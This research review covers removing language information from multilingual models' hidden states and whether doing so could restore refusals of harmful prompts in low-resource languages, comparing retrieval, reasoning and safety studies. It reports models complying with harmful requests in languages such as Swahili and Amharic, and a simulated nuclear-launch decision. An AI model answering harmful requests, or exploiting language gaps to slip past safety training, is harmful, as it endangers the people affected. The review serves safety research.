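Less extreme imbalances do less damage. Erasure gives the two languages the same average state, so any linear harm score computed from the erased states must have the same average in both. Suppose again that 50% of English prompts and 10% of Swahili prompts are harmful, and that harmful prompts score $d$ points higher on average than harmless ones in each language. The average English score is then the harmless English average plus $0.5d$, and the average Swahili score is the harmless Swahili average plus $0.1d$. These are equal only if harmless English prompts score $0.4d$ lower on average than harmless Swahili ones. The gap between harmful English and harmless Swahili prompts therefore shrinks from $d$ to $0.6d$, which makes it harder to find one cutoff that works for both languages.

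*Erasing the Wrong Thing* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) proves the general version. If the task and the erased attribute are associated, no linear score can both separate the task's two classes and have the same average within each class for every value of the attribute. This is the linear counterpart of Zhao and Gordon's limit for fully invariant representations. It is less strict because a nonlinear classifier may still find information that a linear one cannot.

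Their main test used chest X-rays. The task was to detect a collapsed lung after erasing information about whether the patient had a chest tube, a common treatment for it. About 88% of the images with a tube showed a collapsed lung, compared with 11% of those without. After LEACE, a linear classifier diagnosed collapsed lungs less accurately, and the tube was still detectable among patients with the same diagnosis.

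They propose a variant that equalises the averages separately within each class, a linear counterpart of the within-class matching suggested for adversarial training. In the X-ray test, it recovered most of the accuracy that linear diagnosis had lost under LEACE. The variant can remove two directions instead of one, which would delete everything in the two-dimensional example but hardly matters in a real model. Ravfogel and colleagues tried something similar in 2020, training each INLP classifier on examples from a single class.

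This variant needs harm labels in both languages. An easier precaution is to fit the eraser on translations of the same texts, so that the content is equally harmful in every language without any labeling. Any parallel text would give this balance, including news articles, but an eraser fitted on news may work less well on harmful requests.

### Where erasing language helped

The best results come from document search. In *The Medium Is Not the Message*, Fan, Sachan and colleagues (2025) used summaries of Swiss court decisions published in German, French and Italian. They pooled the summaries from two languages, turned each into a single vector with one of ten embedding models, and checked how often a summary's nearest neighbour was its counterpart in the other language. Then they used LEACE to erase language from the vectors and checked again.

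| Embedding model | Languages | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| E5-large | German, Italian | 17.5% | 82.6% |
| E5-base | German, French | 17.8% | 74.8% |
| Nomic-v2 | German, French | 59.6% | 76.7% |
| E5-large | French, Italian | 83.1% | 98.3% |
| MiniLM | German, Italian | 0.3% | 2.3% |

Before erasure, a German summary's nearest neighbours were mostly other German summaries, because sharing a language made vectors more similar than sharing a case did. Across this and the other sets of paired documents, erasure helped more where a single direction accounted for more of the variation between vectors (a correlation of 0.79). For German and French, that direction corresponded almost exactly to language. MiniLM still failed after erasure, presumably because its vectors for the two versions of a case had little in common even with language removed.

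Fan and colleagues fitted each language eraser on the same pool of documents they tested it on, which is the best case for LEACE. They found almost no change in performance on unrelated benchmarks after erasure, but the erasers in that test removed a text's source (newspapers versus congressional bills, for instance), not its language. They also note that LEACE had mixed results in an earlier study of multilingual search, which used short queries instead of whole documents.

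### Where it changed almost nothing

Han, Moon and colleagues (2026), in *Where Do Multilingual Vision-Language Encoders Fail on Low-Resource Languages?*, expected a similar improvement but didn't get one. They studied MetaCLIP-2 and SigLIP-2, models that place images and captions in the same space so that either can be used to find the other. On 1,000 images, MetaCLIP-2 matched images and captions correctly 78.1% of the time for six high-resource languages but only 44.1% for five low-resource ones, including Swahili and Bengali.

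A linear classifier could identify the language of a caption with more than 99% accuracy. LEACE reduced its accuracy to between 3% and 5%, below the 7.7% expected from guessing among 13 languages. Retrieval in the low-resource languages fell from 44.1% to 43.0% for MetaCLIP-2 and from 21.7% to 21.6% for SigLIP-2. Deleting the same number of random directions had about the same effect. INLP with up to 128 directions didn't help either, and no low-resource result changed by more than 1.5 points.

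They then looked for the fault inside the network. MetaCLIP-2 summarises a caption in the hidden state of its final token. Three layers before the end of the text encoder, they replaced a Swahili caption's hidden state with the one from its English version, then ran the remaining layers as usual. Swahili retrieval rose from 22.1% to 69.1%, almost exactly the English score of 69.4%. Using the French version gave 78.7%. The hidden state of an unrelated English caption made retrieval much worse, so the improvement depended on the right meaning and not merely on looking English. The later layers worked well when they received a good representation, but the Swahili caption didn't produce one, and erasing language cannot supply it.

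Part of the difference may come from how the two studies measured success. Fan and colleagues searched a pool that mixed languages, where a constant offset between German and French pushes every French document down the ranking. Han and colleagues report retrieval for one language at a time. If all the candidate captions are in Swahili, their shared offset adds roughly the same amount to every score and barely affects the ranking. Removing the offset would then make little difference, even in a model that represented Swahili well.

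A refusal decision resembles the mixed pool in this respect. The model compares a prompt with a cutoff it learned mostly from English, so a constant offset can put harmful Swahili prompts on the wrong side, as in the worked example. If the model never represented the harm clearly, the vision-language result is the better guide. Han and colleagues tried to erase nonlinear language information but failed, so they leave open whether it plays a part.

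### Erasure in a chat model, and during training

Yamamoto, Kumon and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Lingual Representation Alignment by Token-Level Optimal Transport in a Language-Agnostic Space*, applied LEACE to three generative language models (Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 3 4B and Qwen3 4B). They fitted it on 2,560 parallel sentences in each of 12 languages. LEACE splits each token's hidden state into a part without linear language information and a remainder that carries the language. Their method, CAROT, uses only the first part to match the prompt's tokens with those of its English translation, and moves that part towards its English match. It then adds the remainder back, so the model still has the information it needs to reply in the right language.

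Applying this method while the model answers a question raised accuracy by up to 11.2 points, with the largest gain on factual questions put to Qwen3. The share of replies in the right language usually fell a little, at worst from 77.9% to 72.7%. Accuracy was lower without the LEACE step in 9 of 12 comparisons, which suggests that erasure made the matching more reliable. But most of the gain probably comes from the English translation, since the method copies information from it into the prompt's hidden states.

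The LEACE guarantee proved narrow in practice when Yamamoto and colleagues trained new linear classifiers on a different collection of sentences. These classifiers still identified the language of an erased sentence 50% to 80% of the time for the 12 languages used to fit LEACE, and nearly 100% of the time for six languages left out of the fitting, including Swahili, German and Turkish. An eraser fitted on a dozen languages therefore leaves others easy to identify, and the low-resource languages where refusals fail are the most likely to be left out. Han and colleagues also tested their eraser on new captions, but they had fitted it on the same languages and the same kind of text, which may be why it worked much better.

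Yamamoto and colleagues also trained models to produce the aligned representations without a translation at run time. They alternated between ordinary instruction fine-tuning and training on a loss computed in the erased space. This method beat both plain fine-tuning and an existing alignment method in 11 of 18 comparisons, but the gains were smaller, and it sometimes did worse. For example, on factual questions in languages outside the training set, Qwen3 scored 45.0%, compared with 51.6% after plain fine-tuning.

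One likely reason is that the team fitted the eraser only once, before training, and training then changed the hidden states. When they refitted it to the trained Llama model, its main directions had rotated by 40 degrees on average (0 would mean no change and 90 no overlap). A developer who fitted an eraser once and then ran safety fine-tuning could expect the same problem, unless they applied it after the last layer being trained or refitted it during training.

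### The missing refusal experiment

Nobody appears to have published an experiment that erases language identity before or during safety fine-tuning and then measures refusals. CAROT comes closest on the training side, but it tests knowledge, reasoning and reading comprehension, not safety. The nearest safety studies measure harmful replies but don't remove language identity. *LASA* (2026) trains on a layer where meaning matters more than language, and *Multilingual Safety Alignment Via Sparse Weight Editing* (2026) edits the weights directly.

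In 2023, the LEACE paper proposed adding concept scrubbing to fine-tuning, but warned that the model might learn to encode the attribute nonlinearly instead. Its results on gender are another reason for caution. After LEACE removed gender from BERT's vectors for short biographies, the typical gap between men and women in how often a classifier recognised their profession fell from 19.8 percentage points to 8.4. Refitting the classifier on the erased vectors raised the gap to 15.8. Because gender and profession are associated, some information about gender within each profession was bound to remain, and the refitted classifier probably used it. Safety fine-tuning after erasure would also be a kind of refitting, with every later layer free to adapt.

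A convincing experiment would compare three versions of the same model after identical English safety training: one with language erased, one with the same number of random directions deleted, and one with nothing deleted. It would need parallel prompts to fit the eraser, and new probes, including nonlinear ones, on languages not used to fit the eraser.

Erasure would also have to beat ordinary multilingual safety training, which is already strong. Neuwinger and colleagues trained models, without erasure, on template-based safety data in dozens of languages. On a standard set of harmful prompts in nine languages besides English, this cut the average attack success rate for Llama 3.1 from 3.3% to 0.9%. In Bengali, Swahili and Javanese, the rate fell from 4.3% to 1.7%. A model trained on RefusEU scored 0.0% on the same test, although that dataset includes only one of the nine languages, Italian.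 With rates this low, erasure could hardly show an advantage on attack success alone. It would have to match these rates with less training data, or with fewer false refusals and more replies in the right language.

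## Removing language during reasoning, and what a re-test found

In *When Less Language is More*, Zhao, Guo and colleagues (2025) weakened language information in the middle layers and restored it before the model wrote, using reasoning problems instead of refusals. They reported more correct answers in every model they tried. (They are a different team from the Zhao and colleagues who proved the limits on invariant representations.) Punglia, Telwadkar and colleagues (2026) re-tested the method in *Beyond Accuracy* and found that accuracy can rise because the model has switched languages.

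### Weaker in the middle, stronger at the end

The idea came from neuroscience. The brain areas that process language stay largely inactive while people reason, so Zhao and colleagues guessed that a language model's reasoning might also be separable from its handling of language. If so, language information in the middle layers could interfere with reasoning.

To find the language directions, they translated 7,500 competition maths problems from English into ten other languages with Google Translate. From the final token's hidden states at each layer, they computed the matrix $M_s$ of directions that separate the language averages, as in the earlier projection method, but they gave the edit an adjustable strength $\lambda$:

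$$h' = h - \lambda\, M_s M_s^\top h$$

A value of 1 would delete the language component. Zhao and colleagues used values between 0 and 0.4 in the middle layers, which shrink the component, and between 0 and −0.4 in the upper layers, which enlarge it. The edit repeats at every layer, so its effect can build up. At $\lambda = 0.3$, ten middle layers would leave less than 3% of the component if its directions stayed the same and no layer added anything back. In a real model, the directions change and layers add some of it back. The edit applies only to the prompt, but each new token the model writes still draws on the edited prompt through attention.

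They tested ten open models with 1.7 to 32 billion parameters on three benchmarks. MGSM has 250 grade-school maths problems in each of 11 languages. XWinograd, used in five of those languages, tests common sense by asking which of two options fits a sentence. M-MMLU, used in eight of them, is a multiple-choice exam.

Average accuracy rose for all ten models on all three benchmarks, by 0.5 to 3.5 points on MGSM, 1.0 to 5.9 on XWinograd and 0.5 to 4.0 on M-MMLU. For Qwen2.5 7B, the MGSM average rose from 69.82% to 70.76%, or 26 more correct answers out of 2,750. Its accuracy rose from 16.8% to 20.0% in Swahili but fell from 67.6% to 64.4% in Bengali. The model's language fidelity, the share of replies written in the language of the prompt, rose from 79.75% to 84.44%.

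Some of these gains may come from how the team chose $\lambda$. The team searched a grid of values for the best results. Punglia and colleagues found that the publicly released code picks a separate pair of values for each language to maximize the combined gain in accuracy and fidelity, but they could not confirm that the published numbers came from that version of the code. If the team chose the values using the same problems it reported results on, luck would have inflated the gains. Suppose an edit had no real effect and flipped one answer in 20 at random, from right to wrong or from wrong to right. Over 250 problems, the score would typically move by about 1.4 points, and the best of several such edits would look like an improvement. Selection alone could therefore produce a gain of 0.94 points, but it is a less convincing explanation for the 5-point gains on XWinograd.

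### Against ordinary training

Zhao and colleagues also compared the edit with further training, using Qwen2.5 3B on MGSM.

| Method | Average accuracy, 11 languages |
|---|---|
| No change | 55.78% |
| Weakening language, no training | 59.02% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 49.09% |
| Reinforcement learning | 60.33% |

Both kinds of training used the translated competition problems. Fine-tuning the model to imitate translated solutions from a much larger model made it worse. Reinforcement learning did slightly better than the edit on average and much better in Bengali (53.2% compared with 40.8%).

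The fine-tuning result looks unreliable. All 11 of its scores are multiples of ten, such as 80% in English and 30% in Japanese. That would be very unlikely with 250 problems per language, but expected with only ten. The comparison also doesn't report which language the replies were in, so some methods may have scored better by using English more.

### Drift towards English

Zhao and colleagues noticed that risk themselves. When they plotted the hidden states in two dimensions, the other languages moved towards English after the edit, while English barely moved. Even Chinese moved towards English, although Qwen's developers had trained the model heavily on both languages. As the team removed more of the language component, accuracy rose and the models increasingly answered in English, whatever the prompt's language.

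This happened most in languages with less training data. In QwQ 32B, a reasoning model from the developers of Qwen, strong removal raised accuracy in Thai by more than ten points but cut language fidelity from about 90% to below 40%. Removal in the middle layers gave the best compromise between accuracy and fidelity. Removal in the upper layers also sharply reduced fidelity, so the main experiments strengthened language there instead.

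Zhao and colleagues did not test safety in the main experiments or the appendices. They suggest building the method into fine-tuning or reinforcement learning by rewarding middle layers for representing all languages alike. Doing this during safety fine-tuning would provide the missing experiment on refusal.

### Frozen and retrained probes

Punglia and colleagues first checked how much language information the projection removes. In four open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, they trained linear probes to identify which of 11 languages an MGSM problem was in. The probes were right every time on unedited hidden states. The team then deleted ten language directions completely ($\lambda = 1$) and tested two kinds of probe on the edited states. Frozen probes had been trained on unedited states, while retrained probes were trained on edited ones.

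| Model | Frozen probe | Retrained probe | Frozen probe, directions found without language labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 35.7% | 100% | 36.4% |
| Qwen3 8B | 24.3% | 100% | 18.6% |
| R1-Distill 7B | 94.6% | 100% | 99.2% |
| GLM-Z1 9B | 33.7% | 100% | 29.1% |

Guessing would give about 9% accuracy. The table shows one middle layer per model, but retrained probes stayed above 99.7% at every layer and strength the team tried, and even after the team removed up to 100 directions.

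A small example shows how both results can hold at once. Suppose English hidden states lie close to (0, 0) and Swahili ones close to (10, 1). A probe trained on these states will rely almost entirely on the first entry, because the languages differ much more there. After the first entry is deleted, that probe labels every Swahili prompt as English. A new probe trained after the deletion uses the second entry and labels every prompt correctly. The frozen probe's failure shows only that the edit disturbed the information that probe relied on.

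The result also doesn't show that the deleted directions were specific to language. The team also deleted the ten directions along which hidden states varied most overall, which they found without using language labels, and this disrupted the frozen probes about as much (last column of the table). Deleting ten random directions had no effect.

The theorem behind LEACE covers only the data LEACE was fitted on, so the retrained probes' success doesn't contradict it. Punglia and colleagues used competition problems to find the directions to remove, then tested the probes on grade-school problems.

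A second measurement supports the same conclusion. For each problem, Punglia and colleagues took the difference between its hidden states in two languages and calculated what share of that difference's squared length lay along the deleted directions. The share was lowest around the middle of the network, at 24% to 45% on MGSM, so more than half of the difference there lay outside the deleted directions. The team also built directions by comparing each problem with its own translations instead of comparing language averages, but these covered only slightly more, 30% to 46%. Using 100 of them instead of ten raised the share from 48% to 74% in one layer of Qwen2.5, measured on competition problems that weren't used to fit the directions. Some of the difference isn't language identity, because translation also changes the wording and the number of tokens.

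In a refusal experiment, the later layers of a finished model would resemble a frozen probe, and an edit might disrupt them while leaving plenty of language information in place. Layers fine-tuned for safety after the edit would resemble a retrained probe, so an edit that works at inference could stop working during training. Neither probe shows what information the model uses, and Punglia and colleagues did not test that.

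### Correct answers in the wrong language

They then edited Qwen2.5 7B while it solved MGSM problems. They tried 37 settings, varying which directions they used, how many, the strength of the edit and its formula, including one modelled on LEACE. They also introduced a stricter measure, joint accuracy, which counts a reply only if it is correct and in the language of the problem.

| Setting | Correct | In the problem's language | Both |
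|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 62.80% | 99.82% | 62.62% |
| Ten directions, half the standard dose | 65.75% | 80.58% | 53.82% |
| One direction, standard dose | 64.47% | 99.31% | 64.22% |

The setting in the second row had the highest accuracy of all 37. It produced about 81 more correct answers than the unedited model, but about 242 fewer answers that were both correct and in the right language. A user who wrote in Thai and needed an answer in Thai would have been better off without the edit.

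Joint accuracy has to be calculated from individual replies, because the two averages don't determine it. With 65.75% correct and 80.58% in the right language, the joint score could have been from 46.33% to 65.75%. Zhao and colleagues' published averages for this model likewise allow a joint score between 49.57% and 69.82% before the edit and between 55.20% and 70.76% after it. The joint score probably rose, since both averages did, but that isn't certain.

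Deleting a single direction did better, raising joint accuracy by 1.60 points. Punglia and colleagues suggest that a narrow edit can change something useful without damaging the features that determine the reply language, though their experiment doesn't establish this. Only three of the 37 settings had higher joint accuracy than the unedited model. The team used the same problems to choose the best setting and to measure its gain, so the gain needs confirmation on new problems.

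The 512-token limit on replies may have exaggerated the accuracy gains. The unedited model reached it on 79% of Telugu problems and 37% of Bengali ones. Models usually need many more tokens to write a sentence in Telugu than in English. A model that switches to English is therefore more likely to reach its final answer before the cutoff, even if its reasoning is no better.

The re-test doesn't overturn Zhao and colleagues' finding that fidelity rose. Punglia and colleagues applied each setting to all languages alike, whereas the original method apparently tuned the strength for each language and favored settings that raised fidelity. Fidelity also started higher in the re-test, where the unedited Qwen2.5 7B replied in the right language 99.82% of the time, leaving almost no room for improvement. In the original it started at 79.75%, so the stronger language component in the upper layers had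 room to help.

### Changing only the examples

If moving a model towards English improves its maths, there should be simpler ways to do it than editing hidden states. The standard MGSM prompt shows the model eight worked examples before the problem, all in the problem's language. Punglia and colleagues replaced the examples, and the short cue that introduces the answer, with English versions. They left the problem in its original language and didn't edit the hidden states. The table gives changes in percentage points. The first column is from Zhao and colleagues, and the others are averages over nine languages, excluding English and Chinese.

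| Model | Accuracy, best language edit | Accuracy, English examples | Fidelity, English examples | Joint accuracy, English examples | Accuracy, problem also in English |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | +0.94 | +1.78 | −64.71 | −40.49 | +27.02 |
| Qwen3 8B (thinking mode) | +1.27 | +1.87 | −80.44 | −65.24 | +14.09 |
| R1-Distill 7B | +2.40 | +1.07 | −22.49 | −6.71 | +32.58 |
| GLM-Z1 9B | +1.52 | +6.53 | −76.76 | −55.73 | +25.91 |

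In all but one model, English examples raised accuracy about as much as the edit did, or more. They also made the models reply in English much of the time, so joint accuracy fell in every model. Chinese examples had a similar effect on Qwen2.5 and R1-Distill but slightly lowered accuracy for the other two. The 512-token limit cannot explain these gains, because replies here could run to 1,024 tokens for Qwen2.5 and 16,384 for the others.

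This control shows that a change of language is enough to produce gains of this size. It doesn't show that a change of language caused Zhao and colleagues' gains, and some of their results suggest it didn't. On M-MMLU, QwQ 32B had a language fidelity of 13.19% before the edit. A model that answered every question in English would have a fidelity of 12.5%, because one of the eight languages was English. QwQ was apparently replying in English nearly all the time already, and the edit still raised its accuracy from 76.25% to 79.06%. If the fidelity figures are right, a move to English replies cannot explain that gain, though a lucky choice of $\lambda$ might.

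The last column of the table shows that accuracy rose by 14 to 33 points when the problem was in English too. Both methods achieved little by comparison. Most of the gap therefore seems to come from how well the models understand the problem, which neither English examples nor removing a language offset does much to fix. Han and colleagues found the same with Swahili captions.

The models can also answer in the user's language when the prompt contains English examples. When Punglia and colleagues kept the English examples but told GLM-Z1 to give its answer and explanation in the language of the problem, joint accuracy rose from 14.71% to 72.49%, slightly above the 70.44% it had reached with examples in that language. In a second run with a different random seed, it rose from 15.47% to 72.04%, slightly below the original 73.78%. The one-sentence instruction recovered nearly all of the lost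 accuracy, but it didn't reliably beat using examples in the problem's language.

Other work supports the idea that English itself gives many models an advantage. Qi, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *When Models Reason in Your Language*, tested a 32-billion-parameter version of R1-Distill on hard competition maths in 11 languages. The model reasoned in the requested language only 46% of the time. When the team started the model's reasoning with a sentence in that language, this rose to 98%, but accuracy fell from 26% to 17%. On the easier MGSM problems, the same change raised accuracy slightly. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Multilingual Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2025) found that models usually did better when given Swahili or Telugu reasoning translated into English than when given the original. But according to *The Reasoning Lingua Franca* (2025), models that reason in English sometimes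 mistranslate the question and make errors they would probably have avoided in the original language.

### When a safety gain comes from English

An edit that lowers attack success in Swahili could be misleading in the same way. The model might have become better at applying its refusal training to Swahili, or it might have started treating the conversation as English. RefusEU's 8B model gave some reason to suspect the second, since it refused many Slovak questions in English.

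Nawal, Baser and Gurusamy (2026), in *Disentangling Language Effects on Tool Admission and Post-Retrieval Safety*, measured how much the reply language matters by itself. They gave models a harmful request in English and a link to a web page with information that would help carry it out, translated into Chinese, Hindi, Igbo or Swahili. The two conditions differed only in whether the model had to reply in English or in the page's language. Among cases where a model opened the page in both conditions, 50.3% of the English replies were harmful, compared with 57.4% of the replies in the page's language. These figures average four commercial models, including Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4.1, which newer models have since replaced. Most of the difference came from Chinese and Hindi. For these models, an edit that only pushed replies into English could look like a safety improvement of about seven percentage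 points.

An edit could also lower attack success by making replies worse. Nawal and colleagues examined replies labelled non-harmful from four small open models that had to answer in Chinese or Hindi, and found that only 40.0% were real refusals. In 51.5%, the model either blamed language difficulties or wrote something generic, confused or incoherent. Strong removal of language information could easily make such replies more common, since it disturbs the layers a model needs to write fluently in languages other than English.

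English isn't always the safer language. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) tested Anthropic's Sonnet in a simulated decision about launching nuclear weapons. With the same English prompt, the model launched 93% of the time when told to reason in English and 37% when told to reason in Japanese. With both the prompt and the reasoning in Japanese, it launched 7% of the time. Refusing a harmful request is a different task, but Neuwinger and colleagues found a similar pattern in Llama 3.3 70B, where attacks succeeded more often in English than in translation, so moving that model towards English could make it less safe.

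A refusal experiment could guard against these mistakes by using a joint score and a control, as Punglia and colleagues did for maths. The joint score would count a harmful prompt as handled correctly only if the model clearly refused in the user's language, and a harmless one only if it gave a usable answer in that language. The control would be an unedited model given English examples of refusals and ordinary answers, plus an instruction to reply in the user's language. If the control did as well as the edited model, there would be little reason to edit hidden states.

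## Whether language identity stands between recognising harm and refusing

A model that answers a harmful question in Swahili may have failed to represent the harm, or may have represented it and answered anyway. The replies often look the same in both cases, so researchers check the hidden states for a representation of the harm.

Erasing language identity can't add missing meaning, so it could help only when the model already represents the harm in a prompt. Even then, the result depends on why the model doesn't refuse. If the representations of all Swahili prompts differ from those of English ones by the same offset, and that offset makes refusal less likely, removing it could restore refusals. But removing it may not be enough if harm produces a weaker signal in Swahili, or one that points in a different direction.

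### A readable harm signal and no refusal

In *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures*, Aziz, Hanif and Koto (2026) argue that the models they studied more often represent the harm without acting on it. They used PolyRefuse, a set of harmful and harmless English requests with machine translations, and extended it to 23 languages. They classed a language as high-resource if it made up more than 1% of Common Crawl, a large archive of web pages, and as low-resource if it made up less than 0.1%. The low-resource languages were Swahili, Amharic, Burmese, Khmer, Sinhala and Yoruba.

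| Model | Harmful requests refused, high-resource | Medium-resource | Low-resource | Harmless requests refused, low-resource |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 85.6% | 74.4% | 28.8% | 13.5% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 94.5% | 92.5% | 70.3% | 10.1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 83.5% | 69.8% | 32.5% | 5.9% |
| Average | 87.9% | 78.9% | 43.9% | 9.8% |

In some languages, Qwen refused harmful and harmless requests at similar rates. It refused 4.4% of harmful requests and 5.4% of harmless ones in Amharic, and 43.5% and 39.8% respectively in Yoruba.

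To look for harm inside the models, Aziz and colleagues took hidden states from a middle layer at the last token of each prompt. They computed a harmfulness direction $v$ in the same way that abliteration finds a refusal direction, but used only the ten high-resource languages and scaled the result to length 1. Each prompt's harm score is its position along that direction:

$$s(x) = h(x)\cdot v$$

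They then measured how well the score separates the two kinds of prompt in each language, using AUC, the probability that a random harmful prompt scores higher than a random harmless one. An AUC of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. AUC was above 0.85 in most languages, and even the weakest results were far above chance. In several languages, AUC was high but the refusal rate was low, so the models answered harmful requests that their hidden states distinguished from harmless ones.

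However, harmful prompts in low-resource languages scored lower on average than those in high-resource languages, so fewer fell in the range where the models usually refuse. Adding the harmfulness direction to the hidden states increased refusals in low-resource languages, but the team had to add more of it to reach the peak than in high-resource languages.

### What a calibrated threshold repaired

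If harm scores are informative but too low, a threshold set for each language should help. Aziz and colleagues built a gate, a small classifier that uses a prompt's position along ten directions derived from the high-resource languages. They fitted it on high-resource prompts plus 32 harmful and 32 harmless prompts in the target language. When the gate classifies a prompt as harmful, it adds the harmfulness direction to the hidden state. Otherwise, it removes the hidden state's component along that direction to prevent false refusals. The model's weights stay the same.

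The main measure was selectivity, the refusal rate on harmful prompts minus the refusal rate on harmless ones, averaged here over the six low-resource languages.

| Model | Unmodified | Gate, high-resource data only | Gate, with 64 target-language prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 15.3 | 38.6 | 42.4 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 60.1 | 75.6 | 79.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 26.6 | 19.0 | 41.5 |
| Average | 34.0 | 44.4 | 54.5 |

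With the same data, two existing steering methods, CAST and AdaSteer, scored 33.6 and 6.8. CAST did no better than the unmodified models, and AdaSteer did much worse because it refused 52.8% of harmless requests. The gate refused 67.2% of harmful requests and 12.7% of harmless ones, which is a large improvement over the unmodified models but still leaves about a third of harmful requests unrefused.

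In Qwen, the gate had correctly flagged 67.8% of the harmful prompts that still got an answer, so the threshold wasn't the cause of those failures. The worst case was Amharic, where the gate flagged 83.6% of harmful prompts but Qwen refused only 32.2%. Strengthening the harm signal at one layer often wasn't enough to produce a refusal. In Gemma, by contrast, the gate had missed 93.7% of the harmful prompts that still got an answer.

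Aziz and colleagues also report that the gate did not damage general knowledge, but their evidence is weak. Before the intervention, the models scored between 23% and 35% on Global MMLU in four of the languages. Guessing would give about 25%, so the models had little measurable knowledge to lose. The paper gives no English score, so it is unclear whether the models were that weak in these languages or the test format lowered their scores.

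Research outside safety suggests that per-language thresholds can improve accuracy without equalising coverage, the share of questions a model answers. *Lost in Translation, Not in Confidence* (2026) studied models that answer only when their confidence exceeds a threshold. A threshold that gave 95% accuracy in English gave 90.0% in Tamil. Setting new thresholds with 500 labelled examples per language raised overall accuracy to 94.9%, but coverage in Tamil fell to 60%, compared with 85% in English. *One Confidence Threshold, Unequal Coverage* (2026) similarly found that a badly placed threshold explained only part of the gap between languages, because the trade-off between errors and coverage also differed. For refusals, a new threshold can catch more harmful prompts while causing more false refusals, but it cannot make harmful and harmless prompts easier to tell apart.

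### Why another study found almost no signal

*The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages* (Oppong, Sahil and colleagues, 2026) reports a much bleaker result for similar models. The researchers tested Mistral 7B, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B in Twi, Hausa, Amharic and Swahili. Native speakers corrected machine translations of harmful questions, then wrote a second version of each that would sound natural in their own community.

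For each language, the team subtracted the average hidden state of safe prompts from that of harmful prompts at layer 16. They then calculated how much of the English difference, $r_{\text{En}}$, the other language's difference, $r_\ell$, reproduced:

$$\text{signal retained} = \frac{r_{\text{En}}\cdot r_\ell}{r_{\text{En}}\cdot r_{\text{En}}} = \cos\theta\;\frac{\lVert r_\ell\rVert}{\lVert r_{\text{En}}\rVert}$$

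Here $\theta$ is the angle between the two differences. With literal translations, 11 of the 12 language-model pairs retained less than 10% of the English signal, and six of those values were negative. The exception, Swahili in Llama, retained 27.3%. The localised versions gave similar results.

The second form of the equation shows that most of the signal was lost because of the differences' direction, not their length. The published cosines imply that the differences in the African languages were 28% to 60% as long as the English one, which alone would leave a substantial signal. But in those 11 pairs, the differences were also nearly at right angles to the English one.

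The safe prompts make this hard to interpret. Oppong and colleagues took the safe English prompts from a prompt-safety dataset, the Twi ones from a collection of parallel text, and the rest from general instruction datasets. Each difference therefore also includes other ways the harmful questions differ from that set of safe texts, such as topic, length or whether the text is a question, so two languages could have very different values of $r$ even if the model represents harm identically in both.

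The paper's account of the models' replies also doesn't settle why they fail to refuse. Mistral received a Swahili request for help finding a buyer for stolen goods and offered to find one. The main text cites this reply as evidence that the model understood the request but did not connect it to refusal, while the note beside the example in the appendix attributes it to limited understanding of Swahili.

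### An offset, a weaker signal, or overlap

Even with perfect data, the two studies could disagree, because AUC and signal retained measure different things. AUC depends only on the order of the scores within a language, while signal retained depends on how far apart the averages are and in which direction. Shifting every prompt in a language by the same amount can change refusals without changing either measure, because the shift preserves the order and cancels when one average is subtracted from the other.

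Suppose English harm scores average 0 for harmless prompts and 10 for harmful ones, with a standard deviation of 2, and a model refuses whenever the score exceeds 5. The table compares English with three invented languages, assuming scores follow a bell curve and half the prompts are harmful.

| Language | Average scores, harmless and harmful | Standard deviation | AUC | Signal retained | Harmful prompts refused | Refused after matching harmless averages | Refused after matching overall averages |
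|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0 and 10 | 2 | 1.00 | 100% | 99% | 99% | 99% |
| Offset | −6 and 4 | 2 | 1.00 | 100% | 31% | 99% | 99% |
| Weaker signal | 0 and 4 | 0.8 | 1.00 | 40% | 11% | 11% | 99% |
| Overlapping scores | 0 and 4 | 4 | 0.76 | 40% | 40% | 40% | 69% |

The last two columns correspond to mean-centering, which gives every language the same average hidden state. This fixes the pure offset whichever texts supply the averages, but it fixes the weaker signal only if those texts include harmful prompts. Otherwise, the midpoint between harmful and harmless prompts doesn't line up with the English cutoff. An eraser fitted on news articles would therefore probably not fix the weaker signal. When the scores of harmful and harmless prompts overlap, matching the overall averages catches more harmful prompts but also raises false refusals from 11% to 31%.

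The downward shift in Aziz and colleagues' scores could therefore be a language offset that mean-centering would remove, but this is an inference, because none of these studies subtracted each language's average and then measured refusals. Aziz and colleagues describe the shift mainly as a fall in the scores of harmful prompts, which suggests a weaker signal at least as much as an offset.

Two other results are relevant to the offset idea. In *Refusal in LLMs is an Affine Function*, Marshall, Scherlis and Belrose (2024) controlled refusals in ten models more precisely by measuring hidden states from a suitable reference point, instead of only adding or deleting a direction. If the reference point matters, a language that shifts it could change refusals. Aziz and colleagues also trained their classifier with examples from one low-resource language and tested it on another. In Llama, the model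 that most needed target-language examples, the average F1 score was 0.804 with examples from the tested language and 0.628 with examples from a different one. This gap is consistent with a separate offset for each language, but also with differences in signal strength.

### Harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones

The high AUC scores may be inflated. PolyRefuse takes its harmless prompts from a general instruction dataset, so a classifier could separate them from the harmful ones by tone or vocabulary. *Hard Negatives Reveal What Easy Negatives Hide* (Balani and Panda, 2026) tested this by training probes on English prompts and applying them to nine other languages. The harmless prompts were ordinary instructions in one run and came from XSTest in the other. XSTest contains harmless requests that sound dangerous, such as asking how to kill a computer process. The table gives AUC scores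 for some of the languages.

| Language | Qwen2.5 7B, ordinary prompts | Qwen2.5 7B, XSTest | Aya Expanse 8B, ordinary prompts | Aya Expanse 8B, XSTest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 1.000 | 0.997 | 1.000 | 0.998 |
| French | 1.000 | 0.993 | 0.989 | 0.995 |
| Hindi | 1.000 | 0.931 | 0.999 | 0.980 |
| Telugu | 0.998 | 0.791 | 0.977 | 0.804 |
| Swahili | 0.991 | 0.786 | 0.983 | 0.767 |
| Amharic | 0.977 | 0.561 | 0.912 | 0.547 |

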